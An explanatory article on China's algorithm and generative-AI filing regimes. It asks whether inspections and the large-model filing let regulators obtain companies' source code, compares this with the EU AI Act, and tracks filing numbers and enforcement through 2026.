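Chinese officials can go beyond a company's own description by inspecting the company, and since 2023 they have also tested generative AI models before public release. Inspections are the best argument for the claim that firms must hand over code, because no published list limits what an inspector can request.

### What inspectors can ask for

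Under Article 27 of the 2022 Provisions, services that have to file must also "conduct a security assessment according to relevant State regulations", in DigiChina's translation. Article 28 lets the CAC and the telecommunications, police and market regulators carry out assessments themselves and set deadlines for fixing problems. It also requires companies to keep network records, cooperate with inspections and provide "the necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance".

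That wording could cover source code. Article 21, for example, forbids companies to use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. An inspector who suspected a shopping site of doing this could say that reading the pricing program was necessary, and nothing in the Provisions excludes code from "technical" support. The company might offer its sales records instead, which would show more directly who paid what. But the Provisions don't specify who decides what is necessary, and few Chinese companies would want to challenge the police on this.

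Article 28 applies to every provider of algorithmic recommendations, including those that don't have to file. An inspector could therefore ask for the code of a service that isn't in the registry. If the CAC ever obtained Douyin's code this way, the registry would not have forced ByteDance to hand it over, though the filing might have helped officials decide what to ask for.

Article 29 requires inspectors to keep any commercial secrets they learn confidential, so the drafters evidently expected them to see some. Those secrets could include code, but also datasets or business plans. The Provisions set no penalty for refusing to help an inspector, which Article 32 leaves to other laws. But under Article 33, a company that files false materials can lose its filing and, in serious cases, be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

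In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires services with public opinion properties or social mobilisation capabilities to "carry out security assessments", in Bit Wise's translation, and to file their algorithms under the 2022 Provisions.

Under Article 19 of the 2023 measures, a provider must explain, when officials ask during an inspection, where its training data came from, how much and what kind it used, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give necessary technical, data and other support, much as in Article 28 of the earlier rule. The Chinese verb used for the algorithm is 说明, "explain", which a company could do in a meeting or in writing. However, the duty to give support is open-ended, so officials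 could still use it to demand code.

Chinese authorities have asked for source code outside any algorithm filing. Apple's general counsel, Bruce Sewell, told a congressional hearing in April 2016 that the authorities had asked Apple for its source code within the previous two years and that Apple had refused. A Chinese company might have found it harder to refuse.

Neither Bit Wise nor Pi and colleagues describe an inspection in which officials took a company's code, but these accounts can't rule one out. Pi and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily observe how regulators verify what companies submit, and a company that had surrendered its code would be unlikely to publicize it.

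Officials who needed metaphors to follow ByteDance's explanations might also struggle to understand its code. Sheehan and Du point out that even the developers of deep-learning systems often can't easily explain a particular prediction or recommendation. An inspector who wanted to know why Douyin showed a video to millions of people would probably learn more from the app's records, or from experiments with test users, than from its code.

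### A European law that names source code

Unlike the Chinese rules, the European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions source code. Article 74 lets national authorities see the code of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, if they make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. They must need the code to check whether the system complies with the Act, and they must have exhausted tests and checks based on the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

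Article 92 covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The European Commission can evaluate a model when the information it requested from the company is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. To do so, it can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". Article 92 has applied since August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start at the same time, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

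Brussels can therefore demand source code from AI companies, but that doesn't mean the companies have already filed it there. The same distinction applies in China, where the power is less explicit and has fewer limits. A European company can argue that an authority hasn't yet tried other methods, while a Chinese company can rely only on the word "necessary" in Article 28.

### The large-model filing

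The 2023 measures refer to the existing algorithm filing, but in practice the CAC set up a second, much stricter procedure alongside it for generative AI companies. Lawyers call this the large-model filing, although Bit Wise notes that the regulators don't use that name. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The published rules alone are not a reliable guide, because the CAC added consultations and tests that, according to Pi and colleagues, had no explicit legal basis. It could in principle have added a demand for code in the same way. But the lawyers and researchers who soon described the tests in some detail do not mention a routine demand for code.

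Bit Wise pieced together the procedure from Chinese documents and from interviews with lawyers between April and June 2024. The sources contradicted each other in places, and the procedure kept changing, but it generally went as follows:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing. For many products the process ends here.
2. If the product is public-facing, the company also prepares a large-model filing. Some sources said that companies start this themselves, others that they wait for the CAC to ask.
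3. The company submits its documents to the provincial internet regulator and creates test accounts for officials.
4. Officials test the model before launch. Lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced some of this to other agencies, but Bit Wise couldn't find out which.
5. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
6. The central CAC completes the filing. The provincial regulator announces it, and the CAC adds it to a national list.

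The division of work between the provincial and central regulators is unclear. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial officials ran their own tests, while others said they only forwarded the documents to Beijing. Practice may vary by province. Yin and colleagues describe a simple division in which companies file algorithms with the central CAC and generative AI services with the provincial CAC.

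Officials may also stay in touch with the company after the launch, as they do with social media platforms. A national standard from 2025 requires companies to audit their training data, monitor the model's output and keep managing risks once the service is running.

The documents in this filing go well beyond those in the ordinary one. Bit Wise lists five attachments, and the right-hand column of the table explains what each title usually means.

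| Attachment | What it is |
|---|---|
| Security self-assessment report | The company's account of its own tests and safeguards |
| Model service agreement | The terms on which people use the service |
| Data annotation rules | Instructions for the people who label training examples or judge answers |
| Keyword blocking list | Words and phrases that the service filters |
| Evaluation test questions | Questions the company uses to check the model's answers |

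Of these documents, the keyword list is the closest to a working part of the product, because a company can load the same list into its filter. Anyone who had it could copy that part of the service and see which topics the company considered dangerous. The annotation rules would help a competitor train a model that responds in a similar way. But all five documents together would not be enough to run the company's model.

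### Testing a model from the outside

A test account works much like any other account. The official types a question and sees the answer, but the model runs on the company's computers, so the code and weights stay with the company.

Suppose a tester asks a new chatbot 500 questions and objects to 60 of the answers, perhaps because they give a banned account of a historical event. The company's engineers then fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of acceptable answers. The tester asks the questions again and objects to 10 answers, so the engineers fine-tune it again. The engineers have now changed the model's weights twice in response to a tester who has seen only the chatbot's answers.

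The tester could not always tell why the chatbot refused a question. The model itself might have produced the refusal, or a keyword filter might have blocked the question before it reached the model. If the company provided an account with the filter turned off, the tester could compare its responses with those from a regular account, without seeing any code.

All of Bit Wise's sources agreed that the tests focus on content, which officials can judge by reading answers. There is no official information on the questions they ask.

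Weights would still be useful to a regulator. Officials could run the model on their own computers, ask it as many questions as they liked without the company watching, and check whether the version on the market was the one they had tested. With only an account, they have to trust that the company hasn't swapped the model after the test, although they can repeat the questions on the public service.

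Someone with an account can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them, but an ordinary customer could do the same. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of some of their models, so the CAC can download those weights without a filing.

### Is it a registration or a licence?

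The filing resembles a licence if the CAC can make a company retrain its model before launch. Experts disagree about whether it works as one. Angela Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms were "merely required to register" their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launching. Sheehan wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

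Bit Wise tries to resolve the disagreement, and the lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan on public-facing generative AI. Officials got access to these products before launch and could keep them offline. Zhang's description better fits the ordinary algorithm filing, and perhaps also the experience of companies whose products officials didn't consider public-facing. The definition of "public-facing" was vague, so two lawyers with different clients could honestly give different answers.

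A company that doesn't pass the large-model filing can adjust its model and try again, so it doesn't exactly fail, although some companies may be stuck retrying for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes, so the failure rate is unknown. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, and some of those institutions may never have intended to offer their models to the public.

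Pi and colleagues go further than Sheehan and describe China's whole filing system as "pre-market approval". This seems right for the large-model filing but fits less well with the 2022 Provisions, which let a recommendation service file within ten working days after launch. Yet some app stores now require an algorithm filing number before they list a new app, so a product may need even the ordinary filing before it can reach its users.

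None of this requires the CAC to possess the code. It can block a chatbot because of its answers, just as a health inspector can close a restaurant without knowing its recipes. The licensing dispute is about how much power the CAC has over companies, and Sheehan could be entirely right about that even if the code never left the companies' servers.

Sheehan and Du predicted in 2022 that the registry would give the CAC a basis for further demands. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which many people dismissed as clumsy before the government gradually tightened them. The large-model filing supports their prediction, although the extra demands that lawyers describe are for tests and safety documents rather than source code.

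### Growth and changes in 2026

The totals for the two procedures are easy to confuse. The 5,822 entries that Pi and colleagues counted in November 2025 are ordinary algorithm filings. About 67 percent were for generative AI services and another 20 percent for companies that supply generative AI technology to other businesses. Tencent had the most entries, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19, but 76 percent of the 3,787 organisations had only one.

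Those suppliers are in the registry because of the 2023 rule on deep synthesis. It requires filings from both service providers and the companies that give them technical support, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. The duty to file now covers many of the companies that write the software, which the 2022 Provisions covered only if they also ran the service.

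Some companies also have a financial reason to file. Several local governments offer subsidies for successful filings, and Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan per algorithm.

Far fewer services have completed the large-model filing. The CAC counts these separately from applications that use a model someone else has already filed, which go through a lighter procedure with the local regulator called registration (登记). The 2024 figure in the table comes from Bit Wise. The later figures come from MLex's news summary *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026); *企业AI备案了吗？——从监管执法看AI备案实务* (2026), by Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi, lawyers at Jincheng Tongda; and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

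| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The monthly number of filings has roughly doubled this year, from about 30 between January and April to more than 60 since. In September and October, 133 services completed the filing. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models.

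The claim fits the 955 registered applications especially poorly, because their owners use another company's model, either by calling it over the internet or by using it directly in some other way. A shop that adds a chatbot like this typically has the code for its own app but not the model's code or weights, so it couldn't hand those over if asked. Zhu and Lü say that officials mainly learn from the registration who runs the application, which model it uses, what it offers and how the company handles safety. A company that substantially retrains the model and controls the result itself may need a full filing, but no public rule defines how much retraining counts as substantial.

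Enforcement has also become stricter. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, and its first phase targeted companies that had skipped the large-model filing or registration. Officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in that phase, though this figure covers every kind of violation. Zhu and Lü describe a company that thought it did not have to do anything because its supplier had already filed the model, but local officials told it to complete the procedure.

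The filings now include new kinds of product. The CAC's list for September and October 2026 has three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction, a category that got its own rules earlier that year. In July, officials announced the filings of seven phone-based services, including Apple Intelligence, according to *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026), a notice on the Beijing internet regulator's account, 网信北京. Apple had publicly refused to give China its source code a decade earlier, so it probably wouldn't have completed a filing that required the code, although a Chinese partner may supply part of the service.
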